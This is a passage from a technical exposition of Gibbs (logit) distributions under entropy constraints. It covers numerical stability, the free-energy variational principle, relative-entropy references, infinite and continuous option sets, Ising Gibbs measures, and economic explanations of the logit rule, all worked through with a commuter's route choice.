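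Keeping a bracket and bisecting ln β instead of β solves the problem, because the search covers a range of thousands in a few steps. Judging the result by its entropy instead of waiting for β to settle also helps, because β rises more than twelvefold between the floors of one bit and 0.69 nats while the expected loss changes by only about 0.00004.

Near-ties also make the ready-made upper limit on β loose, because the limit is inversely proportional to the gap between the two best options. In this example, the limit at one bit is about 2,420, while the correct β is 12.7. For exact ties, the limit can fail if one uses the smallest non-zero gap, although Carreira-Perpiñán and Vladymyrov state that it still holds. With losses of 0, 0 and 1 and an entropy floor of 0.8 nats, their formula gives 2.10, below the correct β of 2.87. Doubling β until the entropy is low enough avoids this error.

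Very large losses cause a different problem, because computers can represent exponentials only within a limited range. If every route took 1,000 minutes longer, the best distribution would be the same, but exp(−1,326) is too small for double-precision arithmetic. All three terms would become zero, and the Gibbs formula would divide zero by zero. Large negative losses can make the exponential overflow instead. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, report that this happens when its argument exceeds about 710 in double precision, 88.7 in single precision and only 11 in the half-precision format fp16.

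The remedy is to subtract the lowest loss from every loss before computing anything. The best option then contributes exactly 1 to Z, and no other option contributes more. Any term that still rounds to zero is too small to matter beside that 1. The shift also keeps the entropy accurate. Without it, computing H = βE + ln Z would mean adding roughly 1,326.6 and −1,325.9 to get 0.693, and single precision would leave only about three reliable decimal places.

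Blanchard and colleagues show that the shifted formula is about as accurate as the original. They find larger errors in a common variant that avoids division by computing each probability as exp(−βℓᵢ − ln Z). They also recommend log1p, a standard function that computes ln(1 + s) accurately for small s. At β = 40, the commuter's two slower routes add about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to Z. Double-precision arithmetic rounds Z to 1, so its computed logarithm is zero, but log1p keeps the small term.

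## The Gibbs variational principle and equivalent problems

The Gibbs distribution also solves two close relatives of the choice problem. One is to find the greatest entropy at a given expected loss, which is the form that Gibbs and Jaynes studied. The other is to minimise free energy at a given temperature, where the free energy of a distribution p is its expected loss minus T times its entropy:

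F(p) = E(p) − T H(p)

Machine learning researchers call this last form entropic regularisation, because the entropy term stops the distribution from concentrating on a single option.

| Problem | Fixed quantity | Optimised quantity | Commuter's value of the fixed quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed entropy | Entropy, at least h | Lowest expected loss | 0.693 nats (one bit) |
| Fixed loss | Expected loss, at most e | Greatest entropy | 0.304 minutes |
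| Fixed temperature | Temperature T | Lowest free energy | 0.754 minutes per nat |

With the values in the last column, all three problems give the commuter the same probabilities of 0.749, 0.199 and 0.053.

### The free-energy identity

Let g be the Gibbs distribution at temperature T. The earlier formula for the gap in Gibbs' inequality, KL(p‖g) = E(p)/T + ln Z − H(p), becomes the free-energy identity after multiplying by T and rearranging:

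F(p) = −T ln Z + T·KL(p‖g)

Only the last term depends on p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals g. The minimum free energy is therefore −T ln Z, and only the Gibbs distribution reaches it. This result is the Gibbs variational principle.

The table checks the identity for the commuter at T = 0.754, where Z = 1.336 and −T ln Z = −0.218. In every row, the free energy minus the last column is −0.218, apart from rounding.

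| Probabilities of the routes with losses 0, 1 and 2 | Expected loss | T × entropy | Free energy | T × KL(p‖g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.218 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.500 | 0.523 | −0.023 | 0.196 |
| 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.350 | 0.551 | −0.201 | 0.018 |
| 0.749, 0.199, 0.053 | 0.304 | 0.523 | −0.218 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.000 | 0.828 | 0.172 | 0.390 |

Physicists use the principle mainly when they can't compute Z. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of interacting variables, so summing all the terms of Z is usually impossible (Peltre, 2023, *Local Max-Entropy and Free Energy Principles, Belief Diffusions and their Singularities*). But the free energy of any trial distribution is at least −T ln Z, so physicists can choose a family of simple distributions and look for the one with the lowest free energy. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives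 for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) derives this bound under the name Gibbs–Bogoliubov–Feynman inequality.

### Moving between the problems

A solution at a fixed temperature also solves the other two problems. If p has at least as much entropy as g, then

E(p) = F(p) + T H(p) ≥ F(g) + T H(g) = E(g)

so no distribution with that much entropy has a lower expected loss. If instead p has the same expected loss as g, the two free energies can differ only through the entropy term. Since g has the lower free energy, it must have the greater entropy. *A Finite-State Gibbs Construction from a Recognition Cost* (2026) uses this argument to recover the maximum-entropy result without Lagrange multipliers.

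The reverse problem is to find the temperature that matches a given entropy or expected loss. The search described earlier for an entropy floor also works for a loss target if the slope of the expected loss, −Var(loss), replaces the slope of the entropy.

On a graph of the loss–entropy frontier, the minimum free energy is the height at which the tangent of slope T crosses the vertical axis. For the commuter, the tangent at one bit crosses it at −0.218. Peltre describes the relation between entropy and free energy as a Legendre duality, a way of describing a convex curve by its tangents instead of its points. The frontier lies on or above every tangent, so

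L*(h) = max over T of (T h − T ln Z)

for entropies h between zero and ln n, approaching the maximum only in the limit at the two ends. Any guess at the temperature therefore gives a lower bound on the loss. With T = 1, the commuter finds that no distribution with one bit of entropy has an expected loss below 0.286 minutes. The true minimum is 0.304.

The three problems agree only while the options and their losses stay the same. If a fourth route opens that, like the current slowest route, takes two minutes longer than the quickest, the commuter's response depends on which quantity stays fixed.

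| Fixed quantity | β | Probability of the quickest route | Expected loss | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fourth route opens | 1.33 | 0.749 | 0.304 | 1.00 |
| Entropy | 1.62 | 0.784 | 0.277 | 1.00 |
| Expected loss | 1.54 | 0.766 | 0.304 | 1.06 |
| Temperature | 1.33 | 0.711 | 0.389 | 1.24 |

With a fixed entropy floor, the new route provides some of the required entropy, so the commuter can take the quickest route more often. If the temperature is fixed instead, the new route takes probability from the other three in proportion to their shares, and the expected loss rises by more than a quarter. The free energy, which the commuter minimises in this case, still falls from −0.218 to −0.257.

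### Where ties break the match

When several options tie for best, some solutions of the fixed-entropy problem do not solve the other problems. With losses of 0, 0 and 1 and an entropy floor of 0.325 nats, probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 are optimal, as are many others. But only the even split between the two best options maximises entropy at an expected loss of zero, with 0.693 nats. At any positive temperature, the distribution that minimises free energy also gives the third option some probability and has more than 0.693 nats of entropy. At zero temperature, free energy equals expected loss, so every mixture of the two best options minimises it.

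Allahverdyan and colleagues avoid ties by treating options with equal losses as the same option, which changes the problem when there is an entropy floor. If two of three routes are tied, choosing between those two with a fair coin gives one bit of entropy, but merging them reduces it to zero. To count the merged option as two routes, the agent can replace the entropy floor with a limit on relative entropy from a reference distribution that assigns 2/3 to the merged option and 1/3 to the other route.

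### Reference distributions and the Donsker–Varadhan formula

With a reference distribution q, the fixed-temperature problem is to minimise

E(p) + T·KL(p‖q)

The solution multiplies each reference probability by the usual exponential factor:

p*ᵢ = qᵢ exp(−βℓᵢ)/Z_q, where Z_q = Σ qᵢ exp(−βℓᵢ)

Substituting this formula into KL(p‖p*) gives the general version of the identity:

E(p) + T·KL(p‖q) = −T ln Z_q + T·KL(p‖p*)

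A uniform q only adds the constant T ln n to the free energy, so the solution is then the ordinary Gibbs distribution.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* describes a way to sample from p* without computing Z_q. The agent draws an option from q and keeps it with probability exp(−β(ℓᵢ − ℓ_min)), where ℓ_min is the lowest loss. Otherwise it draws again. If the lowest loss is zero, the average number of draws is 1/Z_q. A commuter who starts from the uniform distribution needs about 2.2 draws on average to sample a route from a p* with one bit of entropy. This average depends on the losses and β but not directly on the number of options, so an agent can use the method on a list too long to check in full.

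Writing fᵢ for −βℓᵢ and dividing the identity by −T gives the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

ln Σ qᵢ exp(fᵢ) = max over p of (Σ pᵢfᵢ − KL(p‖q))

*Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (Singh, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) traces the finite case to an exercise in a 1959 book by Solomon Kullback. The general version is named after Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan for their work in the 1970s, and Arnold Zellner rediscovered it in statistics in 1988. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) describes the result as essentially Gibbs's principle in modern, abstract terms. Many textbooks give only the inequality, but *Information from coincidences* (2026) writes it as an equality that includes the gap KL(p‖p*), which measures how far any particular p falls short of the optimum.

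The formula also has a converse, which *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* states alongside it:

KL(p‖q) = sup over f of (Σ pᵢfᵢ − ln Σ qᵢ exp(fᵢ))

Here "sup" means the least upper bound, and there may be no f that attains it if p gives some option zero probability. Because the penalty is itself the result of a maximisation, one can also interpret it as an adversary who changes the losses.

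Bayes' rule is a special case. Let the options be hypotheses, let q be the prior probabilities, and let each hypothesis's loss be minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data. At T = 1, p* is the Bayesian posterior. For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, and it lands heads once. The products qᵢ exp(−ℓᵢ) are 0.25 and 0.5, and their sum, 0.75, is the prior probability of seeing heads. Dividing each product by this sum gives posterior probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Singh and colleagues use the same identity to show that minimising the penalised loss within a restricted family of distributions finds the member with the smallest relative entropy from the true posterior.

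*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) applies the formula to learning from data. PAC-Bayes bounds control a randomised predictor's expected error on new data in terms of its average training error plus a multiple of its relative entropy from a prior. The distribution that minimises the bound is again proportional to the prior times the exponential of minus the scaled training error.

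### When an entropy limit and a relative-entropy limit differ

Expanding the relative entropy separates the effect of the reference distribution from that of entropy:

KL(p‖q) = −H(p) − Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

At a fixed temperature, using a reference distribution is therefore equivalent to adding −T ln qᵢ to the loss of each option, and this term is larger for less familiar options. If the commuter takes the middle route 80% of the time by default and each of the others 10%, then at T = 0.754 the adjusted losses are 1.74, 1.17 and 3.74. The middle route becomes the most likely choice, although it isn't the quickest. Under an entropy floor alone, the best distribution never gives a slower route a higher probability than a quicker one.

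The difference is just as clear under a hard limit. With a uniform reference, an entropy floor of one bit is the same as a limit of 0.405 nats on relative entropy. In the table, this limit stays fixed and only the commuter's default changes.

| Default probabilities | Best probabilities | Expected loss | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.749, 0.199, 0.053 | 0.304 | 1.00 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.432, 0.557, 0.011 | 0.579 | 1.07 |
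| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

A poor default nearly doubles the expected loss, while a good one reduces it to zero and leaves no randomness. A limit on relative entropy therefore restricts how far the agent can move from its default, whereas an entropy floor keeps it from becoming too predictable. The two constraints are interchangeable only when the default is uniform.

Friedrich notes that relative entropy is infinite if p uses an option that the reference distribution q excludes. An agent whose q gives a route zero probability will never take that route, at any temperature. By contrast, an agent with an entropy floor above ln m, where m is the number of options tied for best, gives every option positive probability.

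### Minimising entropy at a fixed expected loss

Minimising entropy at a fixed expected loss looks like a similar problem, but its solutions are very different. The cautious explorer of Allahverdyan and colleagues solves this problem. They mention the alternative of minimising expected loss at a fixed entropy, but set it aside because their agent decides how much loss to accept.

With three options, one can see the whole problem on a line. Suppose the commuter accepts an expected loss of 0.24 minutes and takes the slowest route with probability t. The probabilities must then be

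0.76 + t, 0.24 − 2t, t

Allahverdyan and colleagues also require that an option with a higher loss never be more likely than one with a lower loss, which keeps t between 0 and 0.08. Entropy is concave along this line, so it has a single peak and a local minimum at each end. The peak, at t ≈ 0.036, is the Gibbs distribution, with an entropy of 0.601 nats.

At t = 0 the commuter uses only the two quickest routes, with probabilities 0.76 and 0.24. At t = 0.08 the probabilities are 0.84, 0.08 and 0.08. The second distribution matches the ε-greedy rule from reinforcement learning with ε = 0.24, in which an agent usually takes the option that looks best but, with a small probability ε, picks at random from all the options. The two distributions have almost the same entropy, about 0.551 nats.

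The ε-greedy end has the lower entropy when the expected loss is below about 0.241, and the other end does when it is above. As the accepted loss passes this point, the probability of the slowest route drops from 8% to zero, and that of the middle route jumps from 8% to 24%. The agent therefore stops using the slowest route just as it becomes willing to accept more loss. Allahverdyan and colleagues compare this to cognitive dissonance, the tendency of people who have invested more in a course of action to narrow their options. This can't happen with a Gibbs distribution, because the probability of the highest-loss option rises smoothly with the expected loss. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 candidate solutions, so finding the best one takes little computing even though the problem isn't convex.

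The link to the ε-greedy rule depends on the ordering condition. Without it, the commuter could raise t to 0.12 and never take the middle route. The probabilities would then be 0.88, 0 and 0.12, with an entropy of 0.367 nats, well below either of the other two. Minimising entropy alone therefore favours rare use of a high-loss route, and the ordering condition is needed to spread the exploration evenly.

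### Inferring a distribution and choosing one

The fixed-loss problem has two interpretations with the same mathematics. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes considered an observer who estimates an unknown distribution, whereas the commuter knows the losses and chooses the probabilities.

An observer who estimates the commuter's distribution can get it wrong. Suppose a colleague knows only that the commuter loses 0.304 minutes a day on average. The maximum-entropy estimate is that the commuter takes the slowest route about 13 days in 250. That estimate is false if the commuter actually chooses at random between the two quickest routes, with probabilities of 0.696 and 0.304, which gives the same average loss. The commuter's own distribution is a choice rather than an estimate, so it can only be worse than another choice or break the constraint. The two-route distribution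 has an entropy of 0.89 bits, so it would break a constraint that requires at least one bit.

The observer's reasoning has firmer support when the data come from a known random process. Sakthivadivel (2025), in *The Relation of Bias with Risk in Empirically Constrained Inferences*, reviews results from the theory of large deviations, which studies the probability of rare averages. If someone picks among the three routes with equal probability every day, a long record with an average loss of 0.304 is very unlikely. But if such a record occurs, the share of days on each route will almost certainly be close to the Gibbs probabilities. If the daily probabilities were some other q, the shares would be close to q times the exponential factor. The observer therefore needs to know the underlying process as well as the average.

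Statisticians disagree about using maximum entropy without that knowledge. Sakthivadivel, following an earlier argument by John Shore and Rodney Johnson, defends it as the only consistent way to add a constraint without extra assumptions. Cosma Shalizi, in *Information Theory and Large Deviations in the Foundations of Statistics* (2019), calls the principle "deeply misguided" as a link between information theory and statistics. This doesn't affect the commuter's solution, which follows from the losses and the entropy floor alone. Even if Jaynes's principle is correct, that wouldn't show that real agents choose this way, since a good rule for guessing someone's probabilities doesn't explain why they have them.

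## Continuous and infinite sets of options

A commuter who picks a departure time instead of a route chooses from a continuum. Every exact moment then has probability zero, so a density p(x) has to take the place of the separate probabilities, and the area under it gives the probability of each interval. Shannon extended entropy to densities by turning the sum into an integral:

H(p) = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx

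When the options form a continuum, the sum that defines entropy becomes an integral, called differential entropy. The proof from Gibbs' inequality still works with integrals, so a Gibbs density with exactly the required entropy is still the only optimal choice. But the entropy now depends on the units or coordinates used to describe the options, and a suitable Gibbs density may not exist.

### Units and reference measures

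A uniform density over an interval of length w has differential entropy ln w. If the commuter leaves at a random moment within a two-minute window, the entropy is 0.693 nats. A one-minute window gives zero, and a half-minute window gives −0.693. A negative value means only that the density is more concentrated than a uniform density over one unit. In seconds, the half-minute window has entropy ln 30 = 3.40 nats, because changing from minutes to seconds adds ln 60 to every entropy.

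Rounding shows why the unit matters. If the commuter rounds the departure time to the nearest multiple of a small step δ, the rounded time has an ordinary entropy of about H(p) + ln(1/δ). This grows without limit as δ shrinks, and subtracting ln(1/δ) leaves the differential entropy H(p). On a fine grid, an ordinary entropy floor of one bit would barely raise the expected loss, since the commuter could meet it by flipping a coin between two moments a second apart.

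A change of units adds the same constant to every entropy, so adjusting the entropy floor by that constant leaves the problem unchanged. A nonlinear change of variable can alter the solution. Suppose a driver covers 60 km at any speed from 30 to 120 km/h, and all speeds have the same loss. The density with the greatest entropy over speeds is uniform, so the driver exceeds 60 km/h with probability 2/3. If the driver instead chooses a journey time between half an hour and two hours, the density with the greatest entropy is uniform over times, and the probability of exceeding 60 km/h is only 1/3.

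The problem therefore needs a reference measure, which specifies which sets of options count as equally large. With a finite list, ordinary entropy uses the measure that counts each option once. *Optimal measures and transition kernels* (Belavkin, 2011) includes the reference measure in the problem and limits the relative entropy from it. The solution has the same form as with a finite list. Relative entropy doesn't depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

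### Squared loss and the Gaussian

Suppose that leaving x minutes before or after the ideal time has a loss of x². The Gibbs density is proportional to exp(−βx²), which is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2β). Shannon calculated that a Gaussian with standard deviation σ has an entropy of ln(σ√(2πe)). Its expected loss is σ², so setting the entropy equal to the floor h gives

L*(h) = e^(2h)/(2πe)

Shannon solved the reverse problem by showing that the Gaussian has the greatest entropy of all densities with a given standard deviation. He called the expression on the right the entropy power and noted that a noise signal's entropy power is at most its actual power.

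For example, the uniform density over the two-minute window centred on the ideal time has an entropy of 0.693 nats and an expected loss of 0.333. A Gaussian with the same entropy has a standard deviation of about 29 seconds and an expected loss of 0.234. The uniform density's expected loss is 42% higher because moments near the edges are as likely as those near the middle.

The minimum expected loss L* rises with the entropy floor h at the rate T = dL*/dh = 2L*, so each extra bit of entropy quadruples the loss. Entropy has no maximum on an unbounded line, so T is finite at every floor. L* approaches zero only as h goes to minus infinity, and at a floor of zero nats it is still 0.059. If the options lie in an interval of length v, the maximum entropy is ln v, and T again grows without limit as h approaches ln v.

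The best density depends on the loss function. If the commuter can only leave late, and a delay of x causes a loss of x, the best density is exponential. By Shannon's formula, an exponential density with mean a has an entropy of 1 + ln a, so the least expected loss at entropy h is e^(h−1). The derivative of this loss with respect to h equals the loss itself.

### When the partition function is infinite

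The method can still work when the list of options is infinite. Suppose the commuter has infinitely many routes, with losses 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Z is then 1/(1 − e^(−β)), which is finite for every positive β. With a floor of one bit, β ≈ 1.48 and the lowest expected loss is 0.294 minutes, compared with 0.304 for the original three routes. The extra routes help very little because the commuter uses them only about 1% of the time.

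In general, a Gibbs distribution exists only if Z is finite for some positive β. If the losses rise too slowly, the sum diverges however large β is. Take the integers from 3 upward as the options, and let option k have the loss ln ln k. Then

Z = Σ 1/(ln k)^β

For any β, (ln k)^β is eventually smaller than k, so the terms eventually exceed those of Σ 1/k, which diverges.

In this example no distribution is optimal at any positive entropy floor. The best option is k = 3, with a loss of 0.094. The agent can keep most of the probability on option 3 and spread a small amount ε evenly over the next N options. This gives an entropy of at least ε ln N but adds at most about ε ln ln N to the expected loss. To meet a floor of one bit with N = 10¹⁰⁰, the agent needs ε ≈ 0.003, which adds about 0.016. With N = 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the added loss is about 0.002. By increasing N, the agent can bring the expected loss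 as close to 0.094 as it likes, but it can reach 0.094 only by choosing option 3 with certainty, which has zero entropy.

The reverse problem can also have no solution. *Maximum entropy and integer partitions* (2020) notes that on a countably infinite set, there may be no maximum-entropy distribution with a given mean.

Ishwar and Moulin, in *On the existence and characterization of the maxent distribution*, consider continuous options with an upper limit on expected loss. A density of greatest entropy exists if the loss has a lower bound, options with losses below the limit fill a positive volume, and exp(−β × loss) has a finite integral for every positive β. Any convex loss that rises without limit in every direction qualifies, including squared distance and absolute distance. A loss with a maximum value does not qualify on an infinite line, because exp(−β × loss) never falls below a fixed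 positive number and so its integral is infinite.

### Entropy that drifts away

A subtler failure occurs when Z is finite for some values of β but not for others. Let option k, again from 3 upward, have the loss

ℓₖ = ln k + 3 ln ln k

The terms of Z are 1/(k^β (ln k)^(3β)). Their sum diverges for β below 1 and converges for β of 1 or more. At β = 1, Z is about 0.564, the expected loss is about 3.25, and the entropy is about 2.68 nats, or 3.86 bits. The expected loss is finite because its slowest-converging part is proportional to Σ 1/(k (ln k)²), which converges. Lowering β raises the entropy of a Gibbs distribution, but β can't go below 1 here, so no Gibbs distribution for this loss has entropy above about 2.68 nats.

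Many other distributions do. Let g be the Gibbs distribution at β = 1. Gibbs' inequality gives H(p) ≤ E(p) + ln Z for every p, so an agent with a floor h above 2.68 nats has an expected loss of at least

h − ln Z = E(g) + (h − H(g))

The agent can't reach this bound because equality would require p to equal g, which has too little entropy. It can approach the bound by mixing g with a uniform distribution over N very distant options, numbered N + 1 to 2N. The table shows the added loss from raising the entropy one nat above that of g. The bound on this added loss is 1.

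| Number of distant options, N | Total probability on them | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 4.1% | 1.21 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.43% | 1.04 |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.043% | 1.006 |

As N grows, the mixtures converge to g, but their entropy stays one nat above that of g because a probability that shrinks towards zero is spread over more and more options. Above 2.68 nats, the loss–entropy frontier is therefore a straight line of slope 1, and no distribution lies on that line. If the agent has only the first K options, a best distribution exists for every entropy floor up to log K, but for floors above 2.68 nats it depends on K, however large K is.

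The coefficient 3 matters, because with a loss of ln k + 2 ln ln k every entropy floor has a solution. Z is still finite at β = 1, but the expected loss is infinite, so the entropy of the Gibbs distributions rises without limit as β falls towards 1.

Harremoës and Topsøe, in *Zipf's law, hyperbolic distributions and entropy loss*, characterise the distributions that can serve as g. Let pₖ be the probability of the k-th most likely option. A distribution with finite entropy can be the limit of others whose entropies stay higher than its own, even in the limit, exactly when it is "hyperbolic", meaning that for every a > 1, pₖ is at least k^(−a) for infinitely many k. Such a distribution has an extremely heavy tail. They call the entropy missing in the limit "entropy loss", which is unrelated to the expected loss being minimised.

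Harremoës and Topsøe apply the result to language. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. In James Joyce's *Ulysses*, the tenth most common word occurs 2,653 times and the hundredth 265 times. If an ideal language had a hyperbolic distribution of words, speakers could convey more information per word by adding rare specialist terms, while hardly changing how often they use common ones. This idea is hard to test because the theorem requires an infinite vocabulary, and *Ulysses* has only 29,899 different words. Harremoës and Topsøe also suspect that estimating the entropy of such a distribution from data may be impossible.

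### Infinitely many interacting parts

Another kind of infinity arises when a system has infinitely many parts. In the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, each point of an infinite grid has a spin of +1 or −1. Each pair of neighbouring spins adds −1 to the energy if they agree and +1 if they differ. An option is a configuration of all the spins, and its loss is the total energy. Friedli and Velenik (2017), in *Infinite-Volume Gibbs Measures*, explain that neither this total nor Z is well defined on an infinite grid, and that every configuration must have probability zero.

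The difference in energy between two configurations can still be finite. If they differ at only a few points, the pairs of neighbours that don't include those points contribute equally to both energies and cancel out. The ratio of the two Gibbs probabilities depends only on this difference in energy.

Roland Dobrushin, Oscar Lanford and David Ruelle based a definition on this fact. A probability measure on the configurations is a Gibbs measure if, for every finite region, the spins inside follow the ordinary Gibbs distribution given the spins outside. The energy in that distribution includes the interactions between the spins inside and those outside.

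The smallest region is a single spin, which has four neighbours on a square grid. If all four are +1, the spin contributes −4 to the energy when it is +1 and +4 when it is −1, so it is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−8β)). At β = 0.5 this is 0.982. With three neighbours at +1 and one at −1, the probability falls to 0.881, and with two of each it is 0.5.

These conditional probabilities may not determine how often a spin is +1 overall. Friedli and Velenik point out that in two or more dimensions, when β is large enough and there is no outside field, most spins are +1 under one Gibbs measure and −1 under another. Both measures have the same conditional probabilities, because a spin surrounded mostly by +1s is likely to be +1 itself, and likewise for −1.

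### Least free energy per site

The variational principle also needs a new form on an infinite grid, because total free energy there is infinite or undefined. For translation-invariant measures, whose probabilities don't change when the whole grid shifts, every quantity can instead be measured per site, where a site is one point of the grid. The entropy per site is the limit, as a block of spins grows, of the block's entropy divided by its number of sites.

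Ruelle (1967), in *A Variational Formulation of Equilibrium Statistical Mechanics and the Gibbs Phase Rule*, proved the principle for particles on a lattice. Write e(ν) for the energy per site of a translation-invariant measure ν, s(ν) for its entropy per site, and P for the limit of ln Z divided by the number of sites in a growing block. Then

min over ν of (e(ν) − T s(ν)) = −T P

*Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* states that, for interactions that weaken quickly enough with distance, the minimisers are exactly the translation-invariant Gibbs measures. The definition of Gibbs measures by conditional distributions also allows measures that are not translation-invariant.

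The free-energy identity has a per-site version as well. In *On concentration inequalities and their applications for Gibbs measures in lattice systems* (2016), the relative entropy per site of ν from a Gibbs measure is

P + βe(ν) − s(ν)

The relative entropy per site is zero exactly when ν is a Gibbs measure for the same interaction. Unlike ordinary relative entropy, it can therefore be zero for two different measures. For example, the mostly +1 and mostly −1 measures of the Ising model have zero relative entropy per site from each other.

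Several solutions can coexist on an infinite grid because mixing distributions no longer raises the entropy per site above their average. An even mixture of two distributions has at most ln 2 nats more entropy than the two have on average. With three routes, this gain is large and makes the solution unique at any positive temperature. Over a million sites, it is less than a millionth of a nat per site, and on an infinite grid it is zero. Free energy per site is therefore linear under mixing, so any mixture of two minimisers is also a minimiser. Physicists interpret the minimisers that are not mixtures of others as pure phases, several of which coexist at a phase transition.

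Ruelle also proved that almost all interactions, in a topological sense, have only one minimiser. The Ising model has two at low temperature because its energy stays the same when every +1 is swapped with −1 and vice versa. Adding even a very weak external field that favours one direction leaves only one minimiser.

Coexisting phases can also differ in entropy, as ice and water do at the melting point. In a lattice model with two such phases, both have the same free energy per site at the transition temperature, so fixing that temperature doesn't determine the weight of each phase, but fixing the entropy per site does. If the entropy floor is halfway between the entropies of the two phases, an even mixture meets it at the lowest energy. The loss–entropy frontier between the phases is a straight line whose slope is the transition temperature, and mixtures reach every point on it.

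## Why an agent's choices might follow the logit rule

An agent that must keep the entropy of its choices above a floor should follow the logit rule, but most people who choose a route or a brand face no such requirement. Economists have other explanations for the same formula. In control-cost models, the agent knows the losses but needs effort to act precisely. In random-utility models, it always takes the option it likes best at the moment, but its preferences vary in ways an observer can't see. In models of rational inattention, it doesn't know the losses, and learning about them takes attention.

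With suitable settings, each of these explanations gives the commuter's probabilities of 0.749, 0.199 and 0.053, so one could not tell from a record of choices among the same three routes which is correct. Their predictions differ when the set of options changes or when the agent knows something about the options in advance.

### Control costs

The idea of a control cost comes from game theory. In *Control Costs* (1987), van Damme studied games in which each player incurs a control cost that depends on how well it controls its actions. Stahl (1990), in *Entropy control costs and entropic equilibria*, used entropy to measure this cost for an agent that steadies a trembling hand. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, gave the approach an axiomatic basis. Their agent tries to avoid mistakes in carrying out its intentions, and subtracts the disutility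 of that effort from the utility of the outcome. From their axioms they derive a disutility function that yields the logit rule in a special case.

A common version is the fixed-temperature problem with a reference distribution q, where q describes what the agent does without effort and T converts nats of precision into units of loss. The solution is therefore the logit rule weighted by q. *Control costs, rational inattention, and retail price dynamics* (Costain, Nakov and Rodari, 2021) applies this version to shops. Suppose the commuter picks among the routes with equal probability when making no effort, and T = 0.754 minutes per nat. The best plan then uses effort equivalent to 0.306 minutes a day and lowers the expected loss from 1 minute to 0.304 minutes.

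The reference distribution lets the model describe inertia. A shop manager who does nothing leaves the price as it is, so Costain and colleagues treat "no change" as a separate option with its own reference probability.

Costain and colleagues measure effort by relative entropy partly because the total then doesn't depend on how the agent organises the decision. For example, the commuter could first decide whether to take the quickest route and, if not, choose between the other two. The first step has reference probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 and a relative entropy of 0.360 nats. The second has a relative entropy of 0.179 nats but occurs a quarter of the time, so it adds 0.045. The total is 0.405 nats, the same as for choosing among all three routes at once. This property applies Shannon's requirement about choices made in stages to effort. Costain and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions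 may not satisfy it. For example, a diner may well find a menu easier to use when the restaurant groups the dishes.

A more basic difficulty is that an agent seems to need to know all the losses to work out the best pattern of errors, but if it knew them, it could simply take the best option. Costain and colleagues reply that an agent can have enough information to calculate the best action, yet the calculation can still take a lot of effort. The sampling method described earlier also helps, because it lets an agent follow the formula without solving the optimisation problem.

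### Random utility

In a random-utility model, the agent makes no mistakes by its own standards. On each occasion, option i has a perceived utility of

uᵢ = −ℓᵢ + εᵢ

and the agent takes the option with the highest uᵢ. The noise εᵢ may represent moods, misjudgements or circumstances that an observer can't see. The logit rule follows if the noise terms are independent and have a Gumbel distribution of scale T, which means that

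P(εᵢ ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/T))

To see why, let yᵢ = exp(−uᵢ/T), so that the highest utility corresponds to the lowest y. Substituting into the Gumbel formula gives

P(yᵢ > y) = exp(−aᵢy), where aᵢ = exp(−βℓᵢ)

This is the distribution of the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random at an average rate aᵢ. Choosing the option with the highest utility is therefore like seeing which of n independent alarms goes off first. Together the alarms go off at a rate of Z = Σ aᵢ, so alarm i is first with probability aᵢ/Z, which is the Gibbs formula.

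The entropy term comes from the noise in the chosen option. The waiting time for the first alarm has the same distribution whichever alarm it turns out to be. The perceived utility of the chosen option therefore averages T ln Z + γT, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, whichever option the agent chooses. Adding back the loss gives the average noise in option i on the occasions when the agent chooses it:

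ℓᵢ + T ln Z + γT = T(γ − ln pᵢ)

Averaging this over the options gives T H(p) + γT, so the agent's average perceived utility is minus the free energy, plus a constant.

For the commuter, T = 0.754 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 58 seconds on each route. When the commuter takes the quickest route, the noise on that route favours it by 0.65 minutes on average. The average is 1.65 minutes for the middle route and 2.65 for the slowest, because a slower route needs more favourable noise to look best. The model doesn't penalise precision or assume that the agent wants variety. Entropy appears only because an agent that picks the best-looking option tends to pick one with favourable noise.

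Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, cite proofs that when the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, only extreme-value noise, the family that includes the Gumbel distribution, gives the logit rule. They add that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for such noise. Gumbel distributions arise as the limit of the largest of many independent draws, but it is hard to see why an error of judgement would be the largest of many draws. Normally distributed noise is easier to justify, as a sum of many small influences, but it gives a different rule called probit.

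### Rational inattention

The economist Christopher Sims introduced rational inattention in papers published in 1998 and 2003. The agent's losses depend on the state of the world, and at first it knows only how likely each state is. Before acting, it can learn about the state in any way it likes, but learning adds to its loss in proportion to how much it learns. Matějka and McKay compare this to asking a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which adds the same fixed amount to the loss. The average number of questions needed is roughly proportional to the reduction in entropy.

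An agent that acts optimally never pays to distinguish between two signals that lead to the same action, since merging them would save information at no loss. Its strategy is therefore just a probability pᵢ(s) of taking option i in each state s. If state s has prior probability π(s), the overall probability of option i is

p̄ᵢ = Σ π(s) pᵢ(s)

and the mutual information between state and action is

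I = Σ π(s) KL(p(s)‖p̄)

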